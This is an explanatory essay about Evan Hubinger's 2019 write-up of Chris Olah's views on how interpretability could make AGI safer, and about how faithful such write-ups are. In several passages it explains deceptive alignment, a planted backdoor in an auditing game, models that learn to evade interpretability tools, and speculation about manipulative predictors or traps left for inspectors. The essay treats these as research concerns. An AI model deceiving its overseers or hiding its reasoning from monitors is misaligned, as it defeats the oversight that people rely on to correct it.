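# "Chris Olah's views on AGI safety": how Evan Hubinger wrote up another researcher's unpublished thinking

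## The 2019 post, its author and its subject

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is an essay that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 1 November 2019 under the username evhub. It describes what another researcher, Chris Olah, thought about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Olah specialises in interpretability, which is research into what a trained neural network computes internally. He had never written down his overall thinking about AGI safety. Hubinger pieced it together from their conversations, and Olah called the account "pretty accurate" in the comments.

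The forum is a website for technical discussion of alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. Hubinger writes that on complex topics where smart people disagree, he likes to collect viewpoints he understands well enough to think from. He calls these hats. He tries an idea out under his "Paul Christiano hat", then under his "Scott Garrabrant hat", and compares how it feels. Christiano was then working on alignment at OpenAI, and Garrabrant worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Hubinger thought that few people in the community had a "Chris Olah hat", and he wrote the post to give more people one.

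This aim is more ambitious than summarizing what Olah concluded about questions he had already considered. Someone wearing the hat should be able to guess how he would react to a new question. If a colleague proposes a new training method, for instance, the wearer might ask whether anyone could look inside the resulting model and check what it had learned. To make such guesses, readers need to know Olah's reasons and have some sense of which matter most to him.

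### The two researchers

Olah left university as an undergraduate to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs, as he told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021). In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to work on their own projects, and he never went back for a degree. He then spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He thinks that for a while he was plausibly the best person in the world at combining machine learning and drawing, and he credits that combination for many of his early contributions.

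The drawing mattered because much of his research involved visualizing neural networks. In 2015 he was second author of the article that launched DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns an image network detects in a picture until, for example, animals appear in the clouds. He also helped develop feature visualization, in which researchers adjust an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible, to see what it detects. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper that treats AI accidents as practical research problems. By the time of Hubinger's post, he was leading OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, and had helped found *Distill*, an online journal of clear, often interactive articles about machine learning.

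Hubinger was much newer to the field. He graduated from Harvey Mudd College in May 2019 with a degree in mathematics and computer science, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of his CV. Before working on AI safety he wrote Coconut, a programming language that compiles to Python, and that background got him an internship at MIRI, he said on the podcast The Inside View. He then joined MIRI's summer fellows program, where he worked with Vladimir Mikulik and others on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper warns that a model selected in training for scoring well on one objective may be pursuing a different objective of its own. After graduating he did theoretical research with Christiano at OpenAI, where Olah ran the Clarity team, and then joined MIRI full-time.

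Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped to start Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger leads alignment science there, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, Hubinger thanks Olah for comments and uses one of his graphs to show how much estimates of the difficulty of alignment can vary.

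### What Olah had published, and what he had not

Olah wrote a great deal. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, a catalogue of the journal's articles, has five entries for that year, and Olah co-wrote two of them. His average blog post had more than 100,000 readers. But he had not published his strategy: how research of this kind would make AGI safer, which of its possible benefits mattered most, and what would have to change in machine learning for the plan to work. Hubinger wrote that those thoughts "haven't really been recorded previously".

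The "really" is fair, because parts of Olah's thinking were already public. Hubinger quotes a passage from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah co-wrote, that suggests giving a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions. He also quotes an older blog post in which Olah compares a neural network to a telescope. A reader who had found both passages would still not have known how they fitted together, or that Olah expected more from the first idea than from the second. Interviews could not have explained this either, because Olah did not give his first long one until 2021, according to the episode notes from 80,000 Hours.

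*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an earlier essay about researchers in general, largely explains why a popular and careful explainer would not say why the work matters. It starts from the programmer's idea of technical debt, the mess that builds up when people write software quickly and never tidy it. Research builds up a similar mess when authors explain results badly, choose poor notation or definitions, or leave ideas in the rough form in which they first occurred to someone. Every newcomer then has to work harder to understand the research.

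Suppose that N researchers are trying to follow one another's work. Each puts effort *a* into writing one explanation and effort *b* into studying each of the others, so each person's total is roughly *a* + *bN*. As the group grows, *bN* becomes much larger than *a*. A writer who takes more care raises *a* once but lowers *b* for every reader. In a group of 50, someone who spends ten extra hours on an explanation and saves each of the other 49 people half an hour saves them about 24 hours in total. Olah and Carter give the example of a blog, where saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves nearly 30 hours. When reading takes too much effort, people retreat into narrower specialities and the field fragments.

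Before November 2019, Olah had explained his views on AGI more or less only in person. He had to repeat the explanation for each new listener, and people who never talked with him about it didn't learn what he thought.

Olah and Carter's main claim is that explaining existing ideas well is a form of research. They argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field can't leave the work to "less skilled non-experts". Hubinger's own research was in alignment theory, so he wasn't a specialist in interpreting neural networks. But he knew the safety debate as a participant, and the safety side of Olah's thinking was the part that needed explaining.

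"Research Debt", an essay by Olah and Shan Carter, calls the work of explaining research ideas clearly "research distillation". The term caught on at the AI Alignment Forum, where Hubinger published his post. The forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, a short guide to the topic, quotes the essay at length. In machine learning, "distillation" also means training one model on another's outputs, so "write-up" is a clearer name for a text in which one person sets out another's views.

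Views like Olah's stay unwritten partly because of how academic credit works. Hubinger describes a field in which researchers earned credit through conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly on whether they beat the previous best score on a benchmark. Hiring, promotion and tenure depended on those papers. An account of why one's research might reduce the danger from AGI can't be judged by a benchmark score.

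Time is another reason researchers don't explain their work well. In Olah and Carter's experience, good researchers find that explaining it isn't worth the energy it would take away from new results. Olah and Carter don't think the cynical theory that researchers like their work to look difficult explains much. People who would like to explain ideas full time lack a career path, places to learn and role models.

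In a side note, Olah and Carter remark that some people hold "a much more developed version of an idea than is publicly shared", often because that version doesn't suit a traditional publication. Other ideas are too unfinished for their owners to want to defend them in public. One way round this is to publish informally, as Anthropic's interpretability team does in *Circuits Updates*. There, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts inside a model. In an accompanying note, the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it shares some minor points because it is unlikely ever to write a paper about them.

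Olah didn't present *Research Debt* as an explanation of his own silence on strategy, so reading it that way is an inference. It seems fairly safe to apply the points about credit and time to him, since these affected almost everyone in machine learning. There is less evidence that he was reluctant to publish half-formed opinions. About two and a half years after Olah called for more people to explain other researchers' ideas, Hubinger explained Olah's views on AGI safety.

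### The safety debate in 2019

Engineers choose a neural network's structure, and a training process then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Olah told 80,000 Hours that no one knows how to directly write a program that does what these systems do, and that the people who build them don't know how the systems do it either. Interpretability researchers try to find out how they work.

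The Clarity team found, for example, that image networks recognise a dog whichever way it is facing by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two results. No engineer wrote this small algorithm, and researchers recovered it by examining the networks' internals. In 2019 the team's best-known results concerned image networks. The work has since moved much closer to everyday safety practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words among the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team.

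Much of the worry about AGI concerned agents, AI systems that take actions in the world to reach goals. A program that moves a company's money around to raise its profits is an agent in this sense, but one that translates a sentence into French is not. Steven Byrnes points out in a comment under Hubinger's post that a robot can't vacuum a floor without modelling the consequences of its motor commands. An agent's need to model consequences makes it harder to trust, because a system can't set out to manipulate anyone unless it models the consequences of its outputs.

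Deceptive alignment is the most troubling case for people who hope to establish safety by testing. Suppose that training produces a model with a goal its trainers didn't intend, and that the model can predict they would alter it if it behaved badly. Behaving well during training then serves the unintended goal. The model behaves as its trainers want only because they are training or watching it, and it may stop once they no longer are. From the outside it looks the same as a model that has the intended goal, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Reading the model's internal computation might distinguish them, if it can be done reliably.

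By Hubinger's account, Olah thought in 2019 that most people in AI safety expected advanced AI to take the form of agents, and that the community had "just accepted" that someone would have to build them. The usual reason was competition. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act will outperform systems which only advise, and Olah mostly agreed. Eric Drexler, whom Hubinger credits in a footnote, was a notable dissenter. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he had described general intelligence as a collection of AI services.

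Even fewer people expected anyone to be able to read the internals of a powerful system. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom held this to be impossible, and he names Olah among the first to attempt it systematically. Amodei admits that what he saw at first hand colours his history, but the same doubts also appear in the comments under the post. Ben Pace contrasted Olah's experience with that of Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, who in Pace's reading had tried to make machine learning systems understandable and had made little progress.

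Olah replied that Pace had described his optimism fairly. He then raised the usual objections himself, that his team had made progress on vision models but the method might fail on models that handle language, make plans, learn by reinforcement or are very large. He called this a reasonable concern, but answered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, so critics risked moving the goalposts each time researchers made progress. That is a good reason not to trust confident pessimism, but it doesn't show that the method would work on larger and different systems. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought that readers still had to defer to the optimists on this point. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he was making "a big bet" on understanding neural networks, one that most other people weren't making.

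## What the post says Olah believed

In their conversations, Olah gave Hubinger four ways interpretability could make AGI safer. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger presents them in Olah's order of importance, then discusses whether such research can succeed on powerful models, how to get more people to do it, and whether it would speed up AI development. Other researchers challenged several of these points in the comments, and Olah or a colleague often replied.

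### Four uses of interpretability

The first idea was auditing, in which developers would look inside a model before releasing it to check that it had learned what they intended. According to Hubinger, Olah said this gives them a mulligan, a golf term for a second try at a bad shot. If they find that the model has learned a dangerous proxy, meaning a stand-in that was merely correlated with the right goal during training, they can throw the model out and try again. Ideally they would also audit as they built stronger systems, not just before release.

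To measure its progress toward audits that find problems reliably, the Clarity team used an auditing game for two researchers. The first alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. The second gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed. The second researcher can use interpretability tools but can't look at the pictures the network gets wrong.

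In this example the network still labels dogs alone and cats alone correctly, so it would make almost no errors on an ordinary test with few mixed pictures. But an auditor who traced what leads the network to answer "rifle" might find dog and cat detectors among the causes, even though neither animal is evidence of a rifle.

Olah hoped that people who could reliably win this auditing game would also catch real alignment problems. Hubinger gives no results from the game, which is easier than the real task in one respect, because the network isn't trying to hide anything. Hubinger therefore claims only that auditing should help a lot with ordinary faults as long as the model isn't actively deceiving the tools, as a deceptively aligned model might.

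The second use was deliberate design. Researchers in 2019 mostly improved models by trying many techniques on a benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. Olah thought that with much better tools, they could find out why a model worked and use that knowledge to improve it. They would also have a better idea of when it would fail.

Olah also expected a less obvious benefit, which was that people who had seen a model's internals analysed would notice when that work was missing. Knowing nothing about a model's internals was so normal that hardly anyone saw it as a problem. He compared this to people who have only ever seen builders make bridges by piling up wood. They might not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they had watched someone carefully analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when a builder skipped that step.

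The third use was to bring interpretability into training. Trainers usually reward or penalise a model for its output. With good tools they could also judge how it got there, much as teachers ask students to show their work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) had suggested this. It gives the example of discrimination, which may be so subtle and widespread in a model's behaviour that a person judging the outputs finds it hard to criticise. It also points out that essentially all its tools are differentiable, so the standard training method can calculate how to adjust each weight to change what the tools show.

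The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare models by the concepts they use. Hubinger thought an overseer could apply it to successive versions of one model to follow how the model changed during training.

Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained on what the tools show may learn only to look right. It can get a good score by reasoning well, or by reasoning badly in a way that the tools don't pick up. Ben Pace developed a similar worry in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. If prison guards watch one office block and punish any prisoner who digs a tunnel there, the prisoners in that block will do good work, but the tunnel will start from the next block. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised Pace's argument for a newsletter and added that trainers who use the tools during training select for models whose hostile reasoning the tools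 can't detect. Shah preferred to avoid creating a powerful adversary in the first place rather than have to secure one.

This objection is more serious for feedback on process than for auditing, because training puts no direct pressure on the model to evade tools used only for auditing. Developers who want both uses would therefore benefit from reserving some tools for audits.

Microscope AI came last. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, and use those insights to decide what to do. Google Translate is useful for its output, a translation of whatever sentence someone types in. A microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that the system has implicitly picked up. Olah had been thinking along these lines since at least 2015, when he wrote in *Visualizing Representations*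 that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on.

Olah thought, however, that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he was counting mainly on the other three uses. He still had some hope that the field of machine learning might turn away from agents. Hubinger also mentions a case in which the field doesn't change but the largest group of AI developers has a long lead over the next. With very good interpretability tools, that group might keep using microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents.

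A microscope takes no actions in the world, but someone has to train it first. Ofer, a commenter, asked whether Olah was assuming that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions, are generally more dangerous than models trained on data. Olah said yes, and that such agents raise a much wider range of accident concerns. He also endorsed a distinction that another commenter, Gurkenglas, drew between oracles, which answer questions and need some incentive to give useful answers, and microscopes, which "cannot help but understand".

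Ofer wasn't convinced, arguing that a microscope also learns by answering questions, such as which word comes next in a text. In Ofer's view, it differs from an oracle only in how people use it after training, so the training itself has to be safe. Olah had said he would continue the discussion in that thread, but he didn't post in it again.

Steven Byrnes also regarded safe training as an open question. The natural candidate was self-supervised learning, which Byrnes describes in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* as hiding part of the data and training a system to predict it from the rest. Although this seems very safe, Byrnes had argued in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* that such a system, if it ends up in an interactive setting, could include those interactions in its model of the world and start giving manipulative answers. Byrnes had half-jokingly proposed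 running the training in an underground bunker and cutting the power before anyone looked at the result. Even then, a misaligned system might have left traps on its hard drive for whoever inspected it.

Gurkenglas suggested telling the system almost nothing about our universe and having it learn from an abstract game instead. Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would make the system far less useful, since it wouldn't understand, for instance, what causes Alzheimer's disease. Hubinger agreed that self-supervised learning seemed much safer than reinforcement learning and that concerns remained. The discussion therefore didn't overturn Olah's comparison of the two, but nobody showed that a very capable microscope would be safe to train.

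### Turning a network into readable code

All four uses require people to read networks far better than anyone could in 2019. Olah thought of the task as running a compiler in reverse. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and Olah believed researchers could work back from a trained network to code that people can understand. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, whereas much other interpretability research only approximated what a network does in particular cases.

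His reason was that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so with enough work researchers could understand them all, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. His team later argued for this in a series of articles called *Circuits*. The Alignment Newsletter summarises their case as three claims: people can understand a network's features, people can understand the weights that connect those features, and different models learn analogous features. If the last claim is true, the project would take less work, because researchers could reuse much of what they learned from one network on the next.

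Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what "faithful" meant. The plan looked impossible to Wei Dai if the code had to exactly match the network's output on every input, because networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. It also wasn't clear how the plan would work if the code only had to capture the important elements.

Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, discussed his answer with Olah before replying but didn't claim to speak for him. Goh wrote that faithfulness was a matter of degree, since computers round their arithmetic and exact agreement is nearly impossible. He proposed, as a working definition, that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. He thought researchers could round the weights and delete those that made no difference, but shouldn't settle for an approximation of the network. He added that people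 already understand numerical algorithms that handle continuous quantities, such as those that find distinctive points in photographs.

Goh's definition is clear, but it may be too weak for auditing. An auditor would need to find the rule that makes the network detect rifles where dogs and cats appear together. But if the test pictures never show both animals, a readable version without that rule would score as well as the original, so it would count as faithful.

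Wei Dai also asked whether the team could test the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons. Goh said they were already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model and making progress. Wei Dai raised another doubt, which no one answered. Training a model, translating it into code and then correcting its reasoning through feedback seemed to Wei Dai to amount to "programming by nudging", which sounded like a very inefficient way to write a program. Wei Dai wondered whether Olah was counting on future models that need much less feedback.

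### The curve

Even if researchers can interpret today's networks, they might not be able to interpret stronger ones. Olah described what he expected with a graph of a model's interpretability against its strength. The line starts high with linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs, so anyone can see how much each input counts. It then falls for middling models. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger models can express the proper concepts, so the line climbs again until about human level. Olah expected it to drop after that, because models would move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

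Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, would fall on the graph. Olah said he could only speculate wildly without studying it at length. He thought it probably had concepts that human players lack, but said that ordinary vision models also have concepts people lack, and that he had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo's concepts with effort. He pictured the downward slope as gradual, with concepts that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master.

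As evidence, Hubinger's post compares two networks that classify photographs. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah co-wrote, reported that many of InceptionV1's neurons seemed to correspond to meaningful ideas, although others responded to a mixture, such as cats and cars. Olah and his co-authors were still investigating why InceptionV1's neurons seemed more meaningful.

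Olah later described a longer series of models in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the graph. He wrote that a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (an intermediate step between input and output) and very hard if it has one. Large models for similar small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He stressed that these were impressions, not systematic measurements, and that he had drawn the graph as a "vague intuition" for a talk in about 2017.

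These impressions support the dip and the climb, at least for vision models. The peak at human level and the fall beyond it were guesses. If the graph is roughly right, interpretability should stay useful up to AGI but perhaps not far past it. Hubinger thought that would still be valuable if AI passes human level gradually. He also gave his own opinion that the final drop appears only because the graph assumes an unaided human reader. People helped by AI systems might be able to keep up.

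### Changing machine learning

Olah wanted machine learning to become a science in which researchers improve models mainly by understanding them, and in which a large part of the field simply records what existing models do. Researchers might catalogue the circuits that appear in many networks, such as the one that combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs. Hubinger notes that this is effectively microscope use, so such a field would also make microscope AI more practical.

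One way to achieve this was to win over people already in machine learning. Few labs could afford to train the largest models, and interpretability offered everyone else a way to stay relevant. Olah also thought that many easy discoveries remained, and that interpretability research fitted traditional scientific virtues, which many people find motivating.

But researchers need to make a living, and jobs went to those who beat benchmarks. Olah's answer was *Distill*, which Hubinger describes as a sort of "adapter" between the old way of judging research and the new one. It was set up like an academic journal so that other researchers would take its articles seriously and cite them. Unlike a typical machine learning conference, it welcomed articles that visualized a model or explained a known idea better.

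The other way was to bring in neuroscientists and systems biologists. They already know how to trace connections through something nobody designed, judge evidence about a circuit and spot recurring patterns. Olah thought this experience might help as much as expertise in machine learning. He expected them to find funding, many publishable results and much easier experiments working on artificial networks. A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network and repeat the experiment at will, which no one can do with a living brain.

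### Would it speed up AI?

Researchers who understand their models better may also build more powerful ones sooner. Olah accepted that this was a real downside but expected the benefit to outweigh it. He thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network structures and keeps the best. If it can, AI advances faster, but researchers also switch to building systems they understand, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. Otherwise, neither change happens, and auditing remains useful anyway.

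Raemon, a commenter, was wary of the argument because it seemed clever, and described a case it leaves out. Some understanding would be worse than none if opaque methods can never reach general intelligence but moderately well-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to align.

Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably do it too, though with much more difficulty. He thought transparency research would open up additional ways to build AGI that are easier to align. If one of them turned out to be the quickest, even developers who ignored safety would use a safer method.

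Shah didn't think the argument was especially clever. In most of engineering, people who understand the parts and put them together deliberately are more likely to get something that does what they want. Raemon's dangerous middle ground depends on further assumptions about what partial understanding makes possible and how close the field is to that point. Shah conceded that this reasoning would be much less reliable if AI progress jumped suddenly.

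Olah himself replied to Raemon that existing methods were so far ahead of deliberate design that interpretability would bring significant safety benefits, and already had, well before it sped anything up. He said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. The best example of this he could think of was an article he had co-written about the checkerboard patterns that spoil some images made by neural networks, and even that was more about getting models to do what people intend than about beating a benchmark. This is fairly reassuring about the near term, but it also means deliberate design, the second item on his list, was a long way off.

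Byrnes argued that the discussion had mixed up two kinds of understanding. One is understanding what a particular trained model is computing, which is great for safety. The other is understanding why a network structure or training method works well, which mostly helps capabilities. Neural architecture search competes only with the second kind. Byrnes expected the field to make progress on the second kind by default, but thought the study of trained models needed people like Olah to push for it.

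Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. A researcher learns little more from most experiments than whether the score went up or down, but could learn vastly more by looking inside the model. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curves all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there might make the model better at judging shape. But Olah admitted that it wasn't clear how much this helps in practice. While his team was working out where a few extra neurons might be useful, someone else added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

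In 2018 Olah asked a number of respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all said they would care if it could show them how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability research would grow much faster once it could do that, but would then also advance capabilities.

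## How conversations became an approved text, and where errors can enter

Apart from a few quoted passages and his six comments under the post, readers know Olah's views only in Hubinger's words. How much they can trust that wording depends on how Hubinger worked, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* shows enough of his method for someone else to copy it.

### How Hubinger worked

Hubinger began by talking with Olah. He doesn't say how many conversations they had or whether he took notes, but he reports that one of his questions was how Olah imagined interpretability helping with AGI safety. Olah answered with the four uses, and Hubinger built the first half of the post around that answer.

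Hubinger also went back to Olah while writing. In an opening note, he describes the post as the result of "lots of back-and-forth" between them. He doesn't say whether Olah marked up a draft. But he includes a point that Olah wanted him to emphasise, that colleagues on the Clarity team and elsewhere had informed Olah's thinking, so Olah had at least some say before publication.

Hubinger begins the same note by saying that he is not Chris Olah and that everything in the post is his interpretation of what Olah believes, "not necessarily what he actually believes". He then attributes the views claim by claim, naming Olah about forty times as the person who thinks, notes, hopes or expects something. The verbs sometimes show how sure Olah was. For example, Olah "believes" that models will get easier to interpret until about human level, but only "hypothesizes" that the trend then stops. Hubinger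 marks his own opinions with phrases such as "in my opinion" or "I see this as". Where Olah had already published on a point, Hubinger often quotes the passage at length.

Finally, Hubinger published the post on a forum where anyone could comment and Olah could answer. Olah joined to do so, invited questions, and wrote that other members of the Clarity team planned to join too.

### Sorting the sentences

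A reader can test the labelling by asking whose view each sentence gives in two passages, one on feedback during training and one on the curve.

| Claim in the post | What marks its origin | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers can judge how a model reached its output | One of the four uses Olah listed | Olah's view, as Hubinger reports it |
| Such feedback might teach models to decide for the right reasons, or to fool the tools | Quotation from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Published words of Olah and his co-authors |
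| Teachers do the same when they ask students to show their work | "Chris notes" | Olah's view, as Hubinger reports it |
| Rewarding transparency would help with informed oversight | "I see this as" | Hubinger's addition |
| Comparing versions of a model would let an overseer follow its training | Nothing | The tool is the Clarity team's, and this use of it is probably Hubinger's idea |
| Middling models rely on confused concepts | "Chris has a theory" | Olah's view, as Hubinger reports it |
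| InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet | "Chris notes that he has found" | Olah's observation, as Hubinger reports it |
| If the curve is right, interpretability stays useful up to AGI | "If you buy this graph" | Unclear |
| The final drop may vanish with an amplified overseer | "In my opinion" | Hubinger's addition |

Both of Hubinger's additions use ideas from Paul Christiano's research. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough insight into a model's reasoning to judge what it does. An amplified overseer works with a team of AI assistants. Hubinger was drawing on Christiano's thinking as well as Olah's, and he tells the reader so in both places.

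After quoting *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Hubinger explains the basic idea as rewarding the model for being as transparent as possible. But Olah and his co-authors had written about getting models to make the right decisions for the right reasons, and a completely transparent model could still reason badly. The two aims overlap, since trainers can't correct reasoning they can't see, but transparency is what matters for informed oversight, which Hubinger brings up three sentences later. His own interest in oversight seems to have influenced the paraphrase, and readers can notice this only because he put the quotation next to it.

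One sentence can't be clearly attributed to either Olah or Hubinger. The paragraph on auditing begins "First, Chris says" and introduces the mulligan. It then makes an exception for AI that is trying to deceive the tools, "via deceptive alignment, perhaps". Deceptive alignment is a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger had co-written, so the wording is almost certainly his. The idea could still be Olah's. Olah may have raised the limitation and Hubinger supplied the term, Hubinger may have raised it and Olah agreed, or Hubinger may have added it while writing and Olah saw no reason to object. Readers can't tell from the post which of these happened, so they can't be sure how much Olah expected from auditing.

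### What Olah added in the comments

Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his "present views", so he endorsed it only as an account of what he thought in November 2019. He also corrected the credit, writing that if the ideas seemed new to people in alignment, the novelty came less from him than from a separate intellectual community loosely gathered around *Distill*. For instance, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

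Hubinger had written that Olah "calls" the idea microscope AI, and that Carter and Nielsen had "also discussed similar ideas". Both statements are true, but a reader would probably conclude that Olah had named the idea himself and that the other two had arrived at a similar idea separately. The acknowledgement of colleagues at the top of the post doesn't prevent this, because it names no individuals and isn't attached to any particular idea.

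Olah also didn't want people to take him as a spokesman for his circle. He pointed out that not everyone in it would agree with him, especially about safety and strategy. A write-up of his views therefore has to credit the others for their part in the ideas without implying that they all agree with him.

Olah's other addition, in his reply to Ben Pace about his optimism, was that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had spent almost seven years obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks, and found the partial answers beautiful. The first three or so years included many false starts, such as visualizing very small networks. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool.

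None of this is in the post, which portrays someone who ranks the benefits of his research and bets on the best ones. That is a serious gap for a reader who wants to predict what Olah would do. If interpretability began to look much less likely to make AGI safe, someone who had chosen it purely for strategic reasons would probably switch to other work, but someone who loved the question might well carry on.

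### Where such a text can mislead

Hubinger was writing for people who work on alignment, so he used their terms, such as proxy alignment, continuous takeoff and decisive strategic advantage. These terms help the forum's readers connect Olah's thinking with what they already know, but it is often impossible to tell whether Olah used them himself. Because each term belongs to a body of theory, readers may assume that Olah accepted the theory too. That assumption is risky because he placed himself in a different intellectual community.

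Selection is harder to notice because readers can't see what a writer has left out. The post explains how interpretability could make AGI safer but barely covers what Olah thought was likely to go wrong without it. Pace noticed this and commented that he didn't have a good understanding of why, or even whether, people on the Clarity team expected AI to turn out badly by default, but nobody replied. Hubinger had asked Olah how his research would help, and that question leads to a list of benefits. If he had asked what worried Olah most, the post might have been rather different.

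Writing also tends to make thoughts firmer. An idea that someone briefly tried out and hedged in conversation gets a heading and a place in an essay's argument. Olah's curve became the centre of a section on whether interpretability would keep working. Olah told readers only later that he had drawn it for a talk to convey a vague intuition.

Olah's approval should catch such problems, but he had social reasons to give it generously. Hubinger had done him a considerable favour, and Olah opened his comment by thanking him. "Pretty accurate" also leaves room for errors that Olah didn't think worth listing. Even so, Daniel Filan relied on the comment, beginning his review by observing that it showed the post to be a good summary of Olah's views. Olah did more than approve the post, since he corrected the credit and supplied a motive. But he was modest in both cases, and people find it easier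 to give credit away in public than to tell a helpful colleague that he has misunderstood them.

Another reviewer, orthonormal, found the content very valuable but disliked the genre, which came across as "weird intellectual ghostwriting". The comparison is only partly fair, because a ghostwriter hides behind the subject's name, whereas Hubinger signed the post and disclaimed any authority to speak for Olah. Still, Olah got a public position on AGI safety without having to write or defend one. He did defend parts of it in the comments, though he left some questions unanswered. Orthonormal couldn't think of a way around the problem, but one alternative is to publish the conversation itself.

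### Checking the post against a later interview

Readers can roughly check Hubinger's post against Olah's 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The interview isn't fully independent evidence, because Olah had read the post and may have picked up some of its phrasing.

Olah described several degrees of success. In the best case, people understand everything inside a powerful system and can be confident that it isn't lying or manipulating them. If that proves too ambitious, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch problems with some probability and get another try, which he compared to a mulligan. Problems caught in earlier systems would at least help society judge how risky later ones were likely to be.

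Hubinger had therefore recorded the metaphor correctly, along with the advice to audit while building up to stronger systems. But he ranked auditing first in importance, while in the interview the second try is a fallback for when people can't fully understand the model. Both can be right, since the most modest use may also be the most likely to work. Still, someone who read only the post would not guess that Olah hoped to detect manipulation by looking inside a model. That hope makes it slightly more likely that the caveat about deception came from Hubinger. The evidence is weak, because Olah was talking about models that manipulate people, and the caveat is about models that deceive the tools.

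Hubinger's account of Olah's views on microscope AI closely matches Olah's own. Olah told 80,000 Hours that microscope AI was harder to achieve than agents or oracles and probably less competitive, as Hubinger had reported. But Hubinger missed how attached Olah was to the idea. In the interview, Olah called it "really beautiful" and said that even a safe future would be rather sad if people lived happily in a world they no longer understood.

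The curve appears less clearly in the interview. According to the interview's summary, Olah suggests that large models may become easier to understand "in some ways", which is a weaker claim than a curve that rises until human level. But 80,000 Hours staff wrote that summary, so it is also a paraphrase.

The biggest difference is in confidence. When the host asked Olah how he saw the alignment problem, he replied that he didn't really have "a very confident take on safety". He said he had often turned out to be wrong and thought that theorising in advance could easily lead people astray, so he preferred to study real systems. Hubinger had introduced him as someone with a lot of thoughts on how interpretability could help. Both could be true, but a ranked list conveys how many thoughts Olah had much better than how little confidence he had in them. His answer may also explain why the post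 doesn't set out what he thought would go wrong.

### Other ways to record a colleague's views

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published conversations with several researchers at about the same time. Three interviewers spoke to Shah in August 2019 for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. With his permission, they released a lightly edited transcript below a bullet-point summary. The transcript includes a bracketed note that Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. Without the note, his remark that extinction would involve deception would seem to apply to every kind of AI catastrophe.

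Readers can compare the summary with what Shah said. One bullet gives his view that AI systems will likely become more interpretable as they get more powerful, because they will use features that people also use. In the transcript, he introduces this point as "a lot sketchier" than the one before. He calls part of it raw intuition with no real argument behind it, and hopes to be able to describe the intuition in a year. The only sign of this uncertainty in the summary is the word "likely". Hubinger may have left out similar caveats about Olah's curve, but readers can't check because he published no transcript.

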